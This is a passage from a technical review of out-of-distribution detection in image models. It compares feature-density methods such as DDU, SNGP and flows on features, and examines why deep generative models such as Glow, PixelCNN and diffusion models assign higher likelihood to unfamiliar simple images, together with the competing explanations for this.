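SNGP uses spectral normalisation and replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as inputs get further from the training data. It combines this uncertainty with the class probabilities into a single entropy value, which can't distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones.

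Mukhoti and colleagues compared these methods on a Wide-ResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over 25 runs. The ensemble averages the predictions of five separately trained networks. The last three columns show AUROC in percent for each unfamiliar dataset.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 95.98 | 94.44 | 89.39 | 88.42 |
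| DUQ | 94.60 | 93.71 | 85.92 | 86.83 |
| SNGP | 96.04 | 94.00 | 91.13 | 89.97 |
| DDU | 95.97 | 97.86 | 91.34 | 91.07 |
| Ensemble, entropy | 96.59 | 97.73 | 92.13 | 90.06 |

DUQ did worse than ordinary softmax entropy on all three datasets. DDU roughly matched the ensemble with about a fifth of the computation. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and TinyImageNet as the unfamiliar data, DDU reached 83.13%, compared with 82.95% for the ensemble, 81.53% for softmax entropy and 78.85% for SNGP. A specialised output layer therefore seems unnecessary on these benchmarks.

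### Flows on features

A Gaussian mixture still assumes that each class has the shape of an ellipsoid. A normalizing flow drops this assumption. It learns an invertible function u = f(z) that turns the features into standard Gaussian noise, and its log density is

log p(z) = log N(u; 0, I) + log |det ∂u/∂z|.

The last term corrects for how much f stretches or compresses the space around z.

Flows trained on raw pixels often rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested whether training on features instead would help. They took 1,792 features per image from EfficientNet, a network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained a flow called RealNVP on them. The table shows AUROC in percent. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits.

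| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Flow on pixels | Flow on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | House numbers | 6.3 | 99.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 56.0 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 6.0 | 73.31 |

Each feature vector has more than half as many values as a 3,072-value image, so Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that high dimensionality alone cannot explain why density models fail on pixels. The features carry more information about what an image shows, and these datasets differ in what their images show.

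Still, 73.31% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers is far below the 94.44% that softmax entropy reached in the DDU tests. EfficientNet was trained on ImageNet classes and the other network on CIFAR-10 classes, but the gap shows that a flexible density model doesn't guarantee good detection.

Ren and colleagues compared flows and Gaussians more directly by fitting both to the same CIFAR-100 features. The flow's AUROC was 1.2 points higher than the plain Gaussian's, but 2.7 points lower once they corrected both for the background density. Subtracting the background density improved on the plain Gaussian much more than switching to a flow did. With only 500 training images per class, the class flows may have had too little data to use their flexibility.

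Flows can also be hard to train. Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*, tried to fit one to image features, but training broke down after about 50 epochs (passes through the data). A lower learning rate only delayed the breakdown.

### Mixtures on ImageNet

DDU's good results on CIFAR have not carried over well to ordinary ImageNet networks. Müller and Hein fitted Gaussian mixtures to unit-length features of their 44 networks. The mixtures had an average FPR95 of 56.3%, worse than softmax confidence (52.7%) and far worse than the scaled Mahalanobis distance (34.9%). The scaled distance did better than the mixture on every network, and the plain Mahalanobis distance did worse than the mixture on only three.

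A likely reason is too little data per class, as it was for the full class covariances of Linderman and colleagues. All four ResNets in the comparison have 2,048 features, more than the number of training images in an ImageNet class. They have four of the five highest FPR95 values, between 77.2% and 89.5%.

Another reason may be that developers trained these networks without spectral normalisation. Mukhoti and colleagues reported that DDU matched an ensemble with ImageNet as the familiar data and ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images from other classes, as the unfamiliar data. But that result covers only one unfamiliar dataset, and a developer who downloads a pretrained network cannot add spectral normalisation without training it further.

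Fitting the density during training does not guarantee good detection. *probly* (Hofman, Damke et al., 2026) compared many uncertainty methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. PostNet, which learns a flow for each class's features alongside the classifier, was among the worst at detecting far-OOD images, while an ensemble clearly beat a single ordinary network.

### Training for tight clusters

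*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) found that CenterLoss made detection worse. CenterLoss penalises the squared distance between each feature vector and the centre of its class. This trains the network to form tighter classes, which might seem likely to help detectors that rely on distance to a class.

Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without the CenterLoss penalty. The detector used a small additional network to combine the scaled Mahalanobis distance, the similarity to the closest class average and the softmax entropy. Ray trained this network to recognise unfamiliar inputs using noise and 5,000 images of house numbers that were excluded from the test. CenterLoss raised classification accuracy slightly, from 93.11% to 93.40%, but lowered the average AUROC over house numbers, 50 CIFAR-100 classes and noise from 94.83% to 93.66%.

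The 1.17-point difference comes from one training run of each version. Over five runs, the version with CenterLoss averaged 93.37% with a standard deviation of 0.85 points, and its best run reached 94.48%. Ray did not repeat the version without CenterLoss, so the difference could be largely due to chance.

The finding is still plausible. Ray suggests that very tight clusters leave less room between classes for unfamiliar inputs to stand out, and that they make the covariance harder to invert reliably. The penalty also encourages the network to discard differences within a class, which may include the information that reveals an unfamiliar input. But Müller and Hein cite contrary evidence from Haas and colleagues, who improved detection on DDU's benchmark by scaling features to unit length during training. Haas and colleagues suspected that the scaling helped by making neural collapse, which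 tightens clusters, happen earlier.

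## Deep generative models can rate unfamiliar images as more likely

A generative model trained on pixels needs no class labels, and it avoids feature collapse because it must model the whole image. It therefore seemed a natural way to implement Bishop's proposal to withhold predictions where the density is low.

The flow models that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on pixels had an AUROC of about 6%, meaning they nearly always rated an image of a house number as more likely than a familiar image. Nalisnick and colleagues had documented this reversal in three families of generative model in 2018.

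### How each family assigns a likelihood

A normalizing flow on pixels works like one on features, with an image x in place of the feature vector. The change-of-variables formula again gives log p(x) as the sum of two terms. The latent term is the log density of z = f(x) under a standard Gaussian, and the volume term, log |det ∂f/∂x|, corrects for stretching by f. Suppose the data are single numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The flow z = 10x turns them into standard Gaussian noise. At x = 0, the latent term is −0.92 and the volume term is log 10 = 2.30. Their sum, 1.38, is the correct log density there. Without the volume term, a flow could raise the score of every image by squeezing them all towards z = 0.

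For a CIFAR-10 image, ∂f/∂x is a matrix with 3,072 rows and columns, whose determinant would normally be slow to compute. RealNVP and Glow, two widely used flows, avoid the problem with coupling layers. Each coupling layer splits its input into two parts, a and b. It leaves a unchanged and feeds it to a neural network, which returns a shift t and a log scale s for every value in b:

b′ = (b + t(a)) · exp(s(a)).

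The layer is easy to invert because its output still contains a, from which we can recompute t and s. Its volume term is the sum of the values of s.

An autoregressive model puts the pixel values in a fixed order and predicts each from those before it:

log p(x) = ∑ log p(x_d | x₁, …, x_{d−1}), summed over all values d.

PixelCNN, the best-known example for images, outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible values. If it always gives the actual value a probability of 1/8, each actual value adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits to the negative log-likelihood.

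A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates an image from a short random vector z. Its likelihood is an average over all possible z, which is too expensive to compute. A second network, the encoder, therefore proposes a distribution q(z|x) of vectors that could have produced x, which gives a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term on the right is high if the proposed vectors reproduce the image well. The second subtracts a penalty for proposals that differ from p(z), the distribution used to generate images. The true likelihood may be higher than the bound, by an amount that varies from image to image. Since the encoder wasn't trained on unfamiliar images, the bound probably underestimates their likelihood by more, so this gap is unlikely to explain why they score too high.

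Generative adversarial networks, another common family, provide no likelihood that is practical to compute, so Nalisnick and colleagues left them out.

Researchers usually report these likelihoods in bits per dimension,

−log₂ p(x) / D,

where D is the number of values in the image. Lower means more likely, and a uniform guess over 256 values costs 8 bits per dimension. Flows give densities rather than probabilities, and a density could grow without limit at the whole numbers that pixels take. Developers prevent this by adding a little random noise to the pixel values in training.

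### The measurements of 2018

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST. The models were smaller than the original Glow so that each would fit on one graphics processor, but they produced good samples. On CIFAR-10 test images, the smaller model scored 3.46 bits per dimension, compared with 3.35 for the original.

They then evaluated each model on test images from its own source and on images of the same size from another source. They also tried random noise and single-colour images, mid-grey for the CIFAR-10 model and black for the other. The table gives the average bits per dimension.

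| Images | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images, same source | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 | – |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | – | 1.833 |
| Single colour | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The CIFAR-10 model needed 1.075 fewer bits per value for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 test images. Each image has 3,072 values, so the average house number was about 3,300 bits more likely, a factor of 2^3,300. The FashionMNIST model needed 1.125 fewer bits per value for digits than for clothing, which made the average digit about 880 bits more likely over 784 values.

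The unfamiliar images received higher likelihoods than even the training images, so overfitting cannot explain these gaps. Histograms showed that the whole distribution of likelihoods had shifted, so the gaps did not come from a few extreme images. A threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images would accept nearly every house-number image.

The models did assign low likelihood to random noise. The CIFAR-10 model gave it almost twice as many bits as uniform guessing would. The failure is therefore limited to certain kinds of unfamiliar image and is most extreme for plain single-colour pictures.

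The CIFAR-10 model was still worse at predicting house numbers than a model trained on them. A Glow trained on SVHN needed 2.057 bits per dimension for SVHN test images, 0.332 fewer than the CIFAR-10 model. Unfamiliarity therefore added about 1,000 bits to the average house number image, but these images need so few bits that the CIFAR-10 model rated them far more likely than CIFAR-10 images.

### Other datasets and the reverse direction

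Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained Glow on CelebA and tested it on house numbers. A Glow trained on ImageNet assigned much higher likelihoods to house numbers than to ImageNet, and modestly higher ones to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a RealNVP trained on ImageNet also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers and CelebA portraits than to ImageNet.

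PixelCNN and VAE models gave the same result for both of the original dataset pairs. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) measured the effect with their own PixelCNNs in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*. The PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 needed 3.12 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 test images and 2.13 for house numbers, a gap close to Glow's. The one trained on FashionMNIST needed 2.78 for clothing and 1.50 for digits. But the CIFAR-10 model needed 3.33 for CelebA portraits, so it correctly rated them as less likely on average.

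The effect disappears when the training and test datasets are swapped. A Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than house numbers, and one trained on MNIST gave clothing lower likelihoods than digits. This rules out the simplest fix, which is to reverse the score and flag images with high likelihoods. Reversing it would raise the AUROC from 6% to 94% for a CIFAR-10 model tested on house numbers, but would make an almost perfect detector almost useless for an SVHN model tested on CIFAR-10. A developer who cannot predict which unfamiliar images will arrive therefore cannot tell whether to reverse the score.

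Stopping training earlier does not help. Nalisnick and colleagues found that house numbers needed fewer bits than CIFAR-10 images at every point they tracked in the CIFAR-10 Glow's training. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap nearly unchanged.

Other groups found the problem at about the same time. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, independently reported that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rates house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 images, and that models trained on FashionMNIST rate digits as more likely than clothing. Shafaei and colleagues found PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, unreliable for detecting outliers. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, found the same reversal in Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

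The models do not generate the unfamiliar images they rate so highly. A flow trained on clothing generates pictures of clothing, never digits, yet Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, found that such a flow assigned clearly lower likelihoods to its own generated pictures than to digits. The reversal is therefore not limited to real test images that the model has failed to fit. A model can assign high density to images it never generates because the region they occupy may be too small for samples to land in it.

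### Latent density or volume

A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of two terms, so Nalisnick and colleagues could check which one raised the likelihood of the house numbers. In the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the latent density was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images, roughly as a detector would need. But the volume term was clearly higher for house numbers, by enough to outweigh this difference.

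Theory also gave a reason to suspect the volume term. The term rewards a flow for stretching the space around the training images, which makes z sensitive to small changes in the pixels. Many other training methods penalise this sensitivity, because small changes are often noise. The public code for Glow limits the scale factors in the coupling layers to values below 1, so these layers can only shrink volumes. Nalisnick and colleagues report that this restriction did not fix the problem.

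To remove the influence of the volume term, they trained a version of Glow whose coupling layers only shift values and never scale them:

b′ = b + t(a).

This layer leaves volumes unchanged. Glow also has layers that mix the colour channels with a learned matrix, but that matrix is the same for every image, so the volume term is constant. Any difference in likelihood between two images must therefore come from the latent density. Images of house numbers still got higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 training images.

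The volume term thus accounts for the reversal in the ordinary Glow, but the reversal also occurred when the volume term was held constant, because the latent density then favoured house numbers. Splitting the likelihood into these two terms shows which one produces the difference in a particular flow, but not why the difference exists. Choi and colleagues used a Glow with a variable volume term, yet they describe house numbers as landing closer to the centre of the latent Gaussian than CIFAR-10 images, which means a higher latent density. The division between the two terms may therefore also vary between implementations.

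Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, applied the same split to individual CIFAR-10 test images. They ranked the images by Glow's likelihood and compared this ranking with the one each term gives. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.9975 for the volume term and 0.588 for the latent density. The volume term therefore also largely determines how an ordinary Glow ranks familiar images. Lu and colleagues suggest that the latent density has less influence because nearly all vectors z in a space with thousands of dimensions have similar lengths and thus similar densities.

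### Diffusion models and flow matching

Diffusion models, which became the standard for generating images, learn to remove noise. During training, the developer adds a random amount of noise to an image, and the network predicts that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

A diffusion model, like a VAE, can provide a lower bound on the likelihood. The bound is higher if the network predicts the noise more accurately, averaged over all noise levels. Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, plotted the errors by noise level. A model trained on CIFAR-10 made smaller errors on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 images across the noise levels. A model trained on FashionMNIST made smaller errors on digits than on clothing when there was little noise, but larger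 errors when there was more. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, used the bound from a CIFAR-10 model to detect house numbers as unfamiliar and got an AUROC of 9.1%.

The other way removes noise along a smooth, reversible path without randomness. The model then acts as a flow with infinitely many tiny steps, and a continuous form of the change-of-variables formula gives its density. Flow matching trains such a model directly by teaching a network which way to move at each point between noise and image. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) measured likelihoods from flow matching. Kamkari and colleagues compared an ordinary flow with a diffusion model. The table gives AUROC in percent. Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets.

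| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Flow | Diffusion model | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 6.3 | 6.4 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 39.1 | 36.0 | 49.6 |
| CelebA | House numbers | – | – | 17.9 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 7.3 | 24.0 | – |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 8.5 | 95.2 | – |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 98.0 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 100.0 | 99.6 | – |

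Newer models still have this problem, though not on exactly the same pairs of datasets. The diffusion model trained on clothing identified Omniglot characters as unfamiliar, while the flow rated most of them as more likely than clothing.

CelebA is a borderline case for CIFAR-10 models. The AUROCs in the table lie between 36% and 50%, while the PixelCNN described earlier rated portraits as less likely on average. How the images are prepared may contribute to these differences, because the portraits have to be cropped and shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Bomatter and colleagues point to a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC on this pair was 99.9% when the CIFAR-10 images were enlarged and 50.2% when the portraits were shrunk. Enlarging had blurred the CIFAR-10 images, so the detector could tell them apart by their blur.

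Lu and colleagues extended the comparison to iGPT, a transformer that predicts an image one element at a time, much as a language model predicts text. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by likelihood under several models. The rank correlation with PixelCNN++ was 0.75 for iGPT and 0.89 for a diffusion model, so models with very different designs produced broadly similar rankings. Smooth images with plain backgrounds ranked as most likely and cluttered ones as least likely. This order is consistent with models rating house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 images.

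The effect is much less common outside images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested normalizing flows on 47 datasets of tabular data, in which each example is a row of measurements. The flows rarely rated anomalies as more likely than normal rows, and detection by likelihood was competitive with 13 other methods. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to tables having fewer dimensions than images, and to their columns being less strongly correlated than pixels.

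## Explanations of the likelihood failure

Researchers have offered several explanations for why a generative model can assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to photographs from its own training source. They disagree most about whether a perfect model would fail in the same way. If it would, density is the wrong score, and training better models will not help. Otherwise, the fault lies in how developers build and train current models.

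Let p be the true distribution of familiar images, q the true distribution of unfamiliar ones, and p_θ the density that the model gives.

### Same average, lower variance

Nalisnick and colleagues looked for the cause in simple pixel statistics. They approximated the model's log density near a point x₀ by a quadratic,

log p_θ(x) ≈ log p_θ(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀),

where g is the gradient at x₀ and H is the matrix of second derivatives. They averaged this over unfamiliar images and over familiar ones and subtracted the results, which cancels the constant. If both sets of images have the same average and x₀ is that average, the gradient term also disappears. This leaves

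E_q[log p_θ(x)] − E_p[log p_θ(x)] ≈ ½ tr[H (Σ_q − Σ_p)],

where Σ_q and Σ_p are the covariances of the pixel values. Unfamiliar images get the higher average likelihood if the result is positive.

To find H, they used the version of Glow whose coupling layers only shift values. Its log density is −‖f(x)‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, where σ² is the variance of the latent Gaussian. The derivation ignores how the shifts depend on other pixels, so only the mixing of colour channels stretches a pixel value, by a fixed factor α_c for channel c. It also ignores correlations between pixels. The difference then becomes

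(1/2σ²) ∑ α_c² [V_c(p) − V_c(q)], summed over the three colour channels,

where V_c is the variance in channel c, added up over all 1,024 pixel positions. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the three values are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers. The difference is therefore

(1/2σ²)(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²),

which cannot be negative, whatever the model's parameters. This would explain why neither stopping training early nor averaging five models closed the gap. It would also explain why swapping the datasets removes the reversal, since CIFAR-10 then has the higher variance. Among the colour datasets they compared, ImageNet has the highest variance and house numbers the lowest, which matches the likelihoods under a Glow trained on ImageNet.

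As a test, Nalisnick and colleagues lowered the contrast of images by moving all pixel values towards mid-grey. The likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and house-number images rose, as the formula predicts.

The assumption of equal averages is only roughly true, because they differ by up to 38 of 256 brightness levels at some positions. Ignoring correlations is a bigger problem. If the flow only multiplied each channel by α_c, training would choose the factors so that the latent values of CIFAR-10 images had variance σ². The formula would then give a gap of about 0.13 bits per dimension, but the ordinary Glow's gap was 1.075. By the same formula, scrambling the pixels of a house number would hardly change its likelihood, although the result would look like noise, to which Glow assigns very low likelihood. The contrast test is inconclusive, because lowering contrast also makes neighbouring pixels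 more alike.

### High density without high probability

A region can have a very high density and still contain almost none of the probability if it is small enough. For example, a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, is densest at its centre, where the density is about e^1,536 times that at a typical sample. But a sample's squared distance from the centre averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78, so nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 from the centre, close to √3,072 ≈ 55.

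The region where samples do land is the typical set. Its definition uses the entropy H(p) = −E_p[log p(x)], the average negative log density. A sequence of N independent samples belongs to the typical set if

|−(1/N) ∑ log p(x_n) − H(p)| ≤ ε

for a small tolerance ε. As N grows, the probability that a sequence belongs to the set approaches one. With N = 1, the definition picks out single images whose log density is close to the average, and it excludes images that are much denser as well as those that are much less dense.

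*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) applies the idea of a typical set to the likelihood failure. Images of house numbers could lie in a dense region outside the typical set, which would explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns them high likelihood but never generates them. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also start from the observation that the typical set and the densest region may not coincide.

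*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) objects that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Its example amounts to a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. In 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. The typical set contains sequences with about 75 heads and excludes the all-heads sequence. Replacing one of its 75-head sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size that is slightly more probable, so neither size nor probability is a reason to prefer the original. The typical set is special only in that its members are about equally probable, and it is unclear why that should matter for detection.

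The measurements of latent density are mixed and don't show whether images of house numbers lie closer to the centre of a flow's latent Gaussian than CIFAR-10 images do.

### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, derive the failure from an identity that holds for any dataset and any model:

E_q[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(q ‖ p_θ) − H(q).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ p_θ) measures how badly the model fits the unfamiliar data, and it is zero for a perfect fit. The entropy H(q) is high for varied, complex data and low for simple data. A poor fit lowers the average likelihood of house numbers, but their low entropy raises it. If the entropy of the familiar images is high enough, house numbers can have a higher average likelihood than the familiar images, even under a perfect model of the familiar images.

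The bits per dimension that Nalisnick and colleagues measured give a rough estimate of both effects. If the bits that a Glow model needs for images from its own training source approximate their entropy, the lower entropy of house numbers reduces their bits per dimension by 1.407 relative to CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-10 model's worse fit to house numbers adds back 0.332, which leaves the measured gap of 1.075.

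A higher average likelihood for house numbers doesn't prove that most house numbers get a higher likelihood than most photographs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often this happens. If the average log-likelihood of unfamiliar images is higher than that of familiar ones by μ, and the two variances add up to s², a random unfamiliar image gets a higher likelihood than a random familiar one with a probability of at least 1 − s²/μ². If μ is five times s, this probability is at least 96%.

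The identity holds, but it doesn't imply that a perfect model would fail. If the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images never produces a house number, a perfect model assigns house numbers zero density. The divergence is then infinite and outweighs any difference in entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge this and accept that poor model fit may be part of the cause.

### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

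Kirichenko and colleagues examined how flows reach high likelihoods. A coupling layer computes b′ = (b + t(a)) · exp(s(a)), where b is the pixels it changes and a is the pixels it leaves unchanged. A large s increases the volume term, but it also magnifies b + t(a), and large latent values have low density. The layer can have both a large s and a small b′ only if −t(a) predicts b well. Suppose the prediction is off by e and b′ is the final latent value. The pixel then contributes s − ½ e² exp(2s) to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. The best choice is s = −log e, which gives −log e − ½. Halving the error therefore adds log 2, or one bit, per pixel.

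Flows such as RealNVP often split the pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every pixel to be predicted has known neighbours on all sides. Since neighbouring pixels are usually similar, the network can predict well from them, whatever the image shows. A flow trained on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits accurately. The values of s were especially large in backgrounds and other areas of uniform colour, which are common in simple images.

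Kirichenko and colleagues found a second mechanism, which they call co-adaptation. Instead of using a checkerboard, they split the image into top and bottom halves. The first layer changes the bottom using the top, the next changes the top using the bottom, and so on. In a flow of three such layers trained on clothing, the first layer predicted the bottom half of a digit poorly. The later layers predicted their halves almost perfectly, although nobody could infer the top of a digit from its bottom after seeing only clothes. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer used it to predict the top.

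To block both mechanisms, they inserted a bottleneck into the network that computes s and t. The bottleneck compresses the network's internal values into l numbers, too few to copy the details of an arbitrary image, and then expands them again. Without it, a RealNVP trained on clothing assigned higher likelihoods to digits than to clothing. With l = 100, clothing had the higher likelihoods, although the two distributions still overlapped considerably. With l = 50 or l = 10, the likelihoods of clothing were much higher. As l shrank, the likelihood of digits fell, while that of clothing stayed about the same.

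The bottleneck was less successful with celebrity portraits, narrowing the gap but still leaving house numbers with slightly higher scores. Dividing the pixels differently, so that information must pass through several layers before it returns to the same part of the image, put clothing ahead of digits on average but left portraits slightly behind house numbers.

These experiments are better evidence of a cause than a correlation with variance or entropy, because the ranking changes when the flow is changed. But they only cover flows with coupling layers. PixelCNNs, VAEs and diffusion models show the same reversal without such layers, so co-adaptation cannot be the general cause. Predicting pixels from nearby ones could be the general cause, because a PixelCNN does this by design.

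### Errors that samples do not reveal

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to an error in the model. They think it reasonable to assume that the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images would never produce an image of a house number, even in infinitely many samples. If so, the correct density for house numbers is zero, and any model that gives them a high density is wrong. They admit that nobody can test this assumption.

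A model can generate convincing images and give held-out familiar images a high likelihood, yet still give unfamiliar images a higher one. Zhang and colleagues show this with a small example. Suppose there are a million possible familiar images, each with a true probability of one in a million, and 10,000 unfamiliar images, each with a true probability of zero. If a model moves 1% of the probability from the familiar images to the unfamiliar ones and spreads it evenly, each unfamiliar image has a probability of 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, while each familiar image has 0.99 in a million.

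Every unfamiliar image is now more likely than every familiar one, although 99% of the model's samples are still familiar. The average log-likelihood of familiar images has dropped by only 0.01, from −13.8155 to −13.8255. If there were just 100 unfamiliar images, moving 0.01% of the probability to them would have the same effect, and the average log-likelihood of familiar images would drop by only 0.0001. The fewer images a source can produce, the smaller the error needed to make them look likely. This applies to simple images, because far fewer combinations of pixels give a smooth picture than a textured one.

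The typical-set explanation requires house numbers to lie within the distribution of CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and colleagues also point out that, if they do, no detector could separate the two perfectly, and a poor model could detect unfamiliar inputs better than a perfect one. They demonstrated the latter by treating a pretrained Glow as the true distribution and training another Glow briefly on 40,000 of its samples. The new model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but its AUROC against celebrity portraits was 98%, compared with 96% for the true density. These consequences are awkward for the typical-set explanation but don't refute it, because a tiny overlap would reduce detection only slightly.

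They trained PixelCNN++ to raise the likelihood of clothing while lowering that of digits. The AUROC for detecting digits rose from 9.7% to 100.0%, while the log-likelihood of clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. The architecture can therefore fit clothing almost as well while separating it from digits, but ordinary training doesn't find this solution.

Training a flow to give certain images low likelihoods doesn't solve the problem for images the developer hasn't anticipated. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to give CIFAR-10 high likelihoods and house numbers low ones, it separated the two but gave celebrity portraits about the same likelihoods as CIFAR-10. They also proved that the training objective cannot rule out such errors. For any model with a bounded density, another exists that gives the training images the same density and any finite list of other images an arbitrarily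 high density. The architecture and training procedure determine which of these models the developer gets.

### One Gaussian for several clusters

One possible source of error is the latent distribution, also called the prior, which is usually a single Gaussian. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point out that many datasets consist of separate clusters, such as trousers and sneakers. A flow is continuous and invertible, so it cannot split one Gaussian in two. It has to assign some density to the region between the clusters, where no training data lie.

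Small flows were first trained on two clusters of points in the plane and tested on points halfway between the clusters. With a single Gaussian as the prior, the average log-likelihood was −3.25 for familiar points and −4.87 for the points in between. With one Gaussian per cluster, the average for the points in between dropped to −40.11.

The change also helped with images. In a Glow trained only on trousers and sneakers, the negative log-likelihood of digits, where higher means less likely, rose from 1,372 with one Gaussian to 2,680 with two. In a VAE, it rose from 1,648 to 2,822. Models trained on FashionMNIST in this way gave digits lower likelihoods than clothing. In models trained on CIFAR-10, the change lowered the likelihood of house numbers.

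Bridges between clusters explain only part of the failure. Kamoi and Kobayashi also trained models with a single Gaussian on trousers alone or sneakers alone, so there was no second cluster to connect. Digits still got high likelihoods, with negative log-likelihoods between 1,578 and 1,977. The method also requires assigning the training images to clusters beforehand, using labels or a clustering algorithm. Kamoi and Kobayashi used small subsets of the datasets because the full ones would have needed many clusters.

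### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, question whether density can define familiarity at all. An invertible change of coordinates z = f(x) keeps all the information about an input but changes its density to

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The density is 1.6 at x = 0.8, four times the density of 0.4 at x = 0.2. If we record z = x² instead, we divide the density by the derivative, 2x, and get 1 everywhere, so the two points are equally dense. If we record z = x³, the derivative is 3x² and the density is 2/(3x). The point x = 0.2 then has a density of 3.33 and x = 0.8 has 0.83, so the order has reversed. The data are the same in each case, and so is the probability of any range of values. For example, a quarter of the data come from below x = 0.5 whichever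 coordinate we use.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that changing a single coordinate of an image can produce any ranking of inputs by density. Using the typical set doesn't avoid this problem, because a change of coordinates can make the density uniform, and every point is then typical. Fixing the distribution in advance, say as a standard Gaussian, doesn't avoid it either, because some changes of coordinates preserve the whole distribution while swapping the densities of two chosen points. Ordinary image processing, such as resizing or high-dynamic-range correction, also changes the representation, and developers rarely choose a representation with detection in mind.

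Bishop's proposal to reject inputs with low density implicitly depends on the choice of coordinates. The proposal is right if unfamiliar inputs have a constant density, but a density that is constant in x is not constant in x³. Dividing p(x) by an explicit density for unfamiliar inputs avoids the problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor.

Le Lan and Dinh rely on the principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, an invertible change of coordinates should not affect which inputs count as anomalies. According to appliedAI TransferLab, ICLR reviewers rejected their paper mainly because they disagreed with this principle. One can reasonably argue that a developer's choice of representation reflects which differences they consider small or large. *On Gradients of Deep Generative Models for Representation-Invariant Anomaly Detection* accepts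 the goal of invariance and looks for a suitable score in the model's gradients.

The argument also does not explain why models trained on ordinary pixels favour simple images so consistently. It shows only that density is not guaranteed to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues add that a density of zero stays zero under any change of coordinates, so inputs that the true distribution never produces cannot end up with a higher density than familiar ones.

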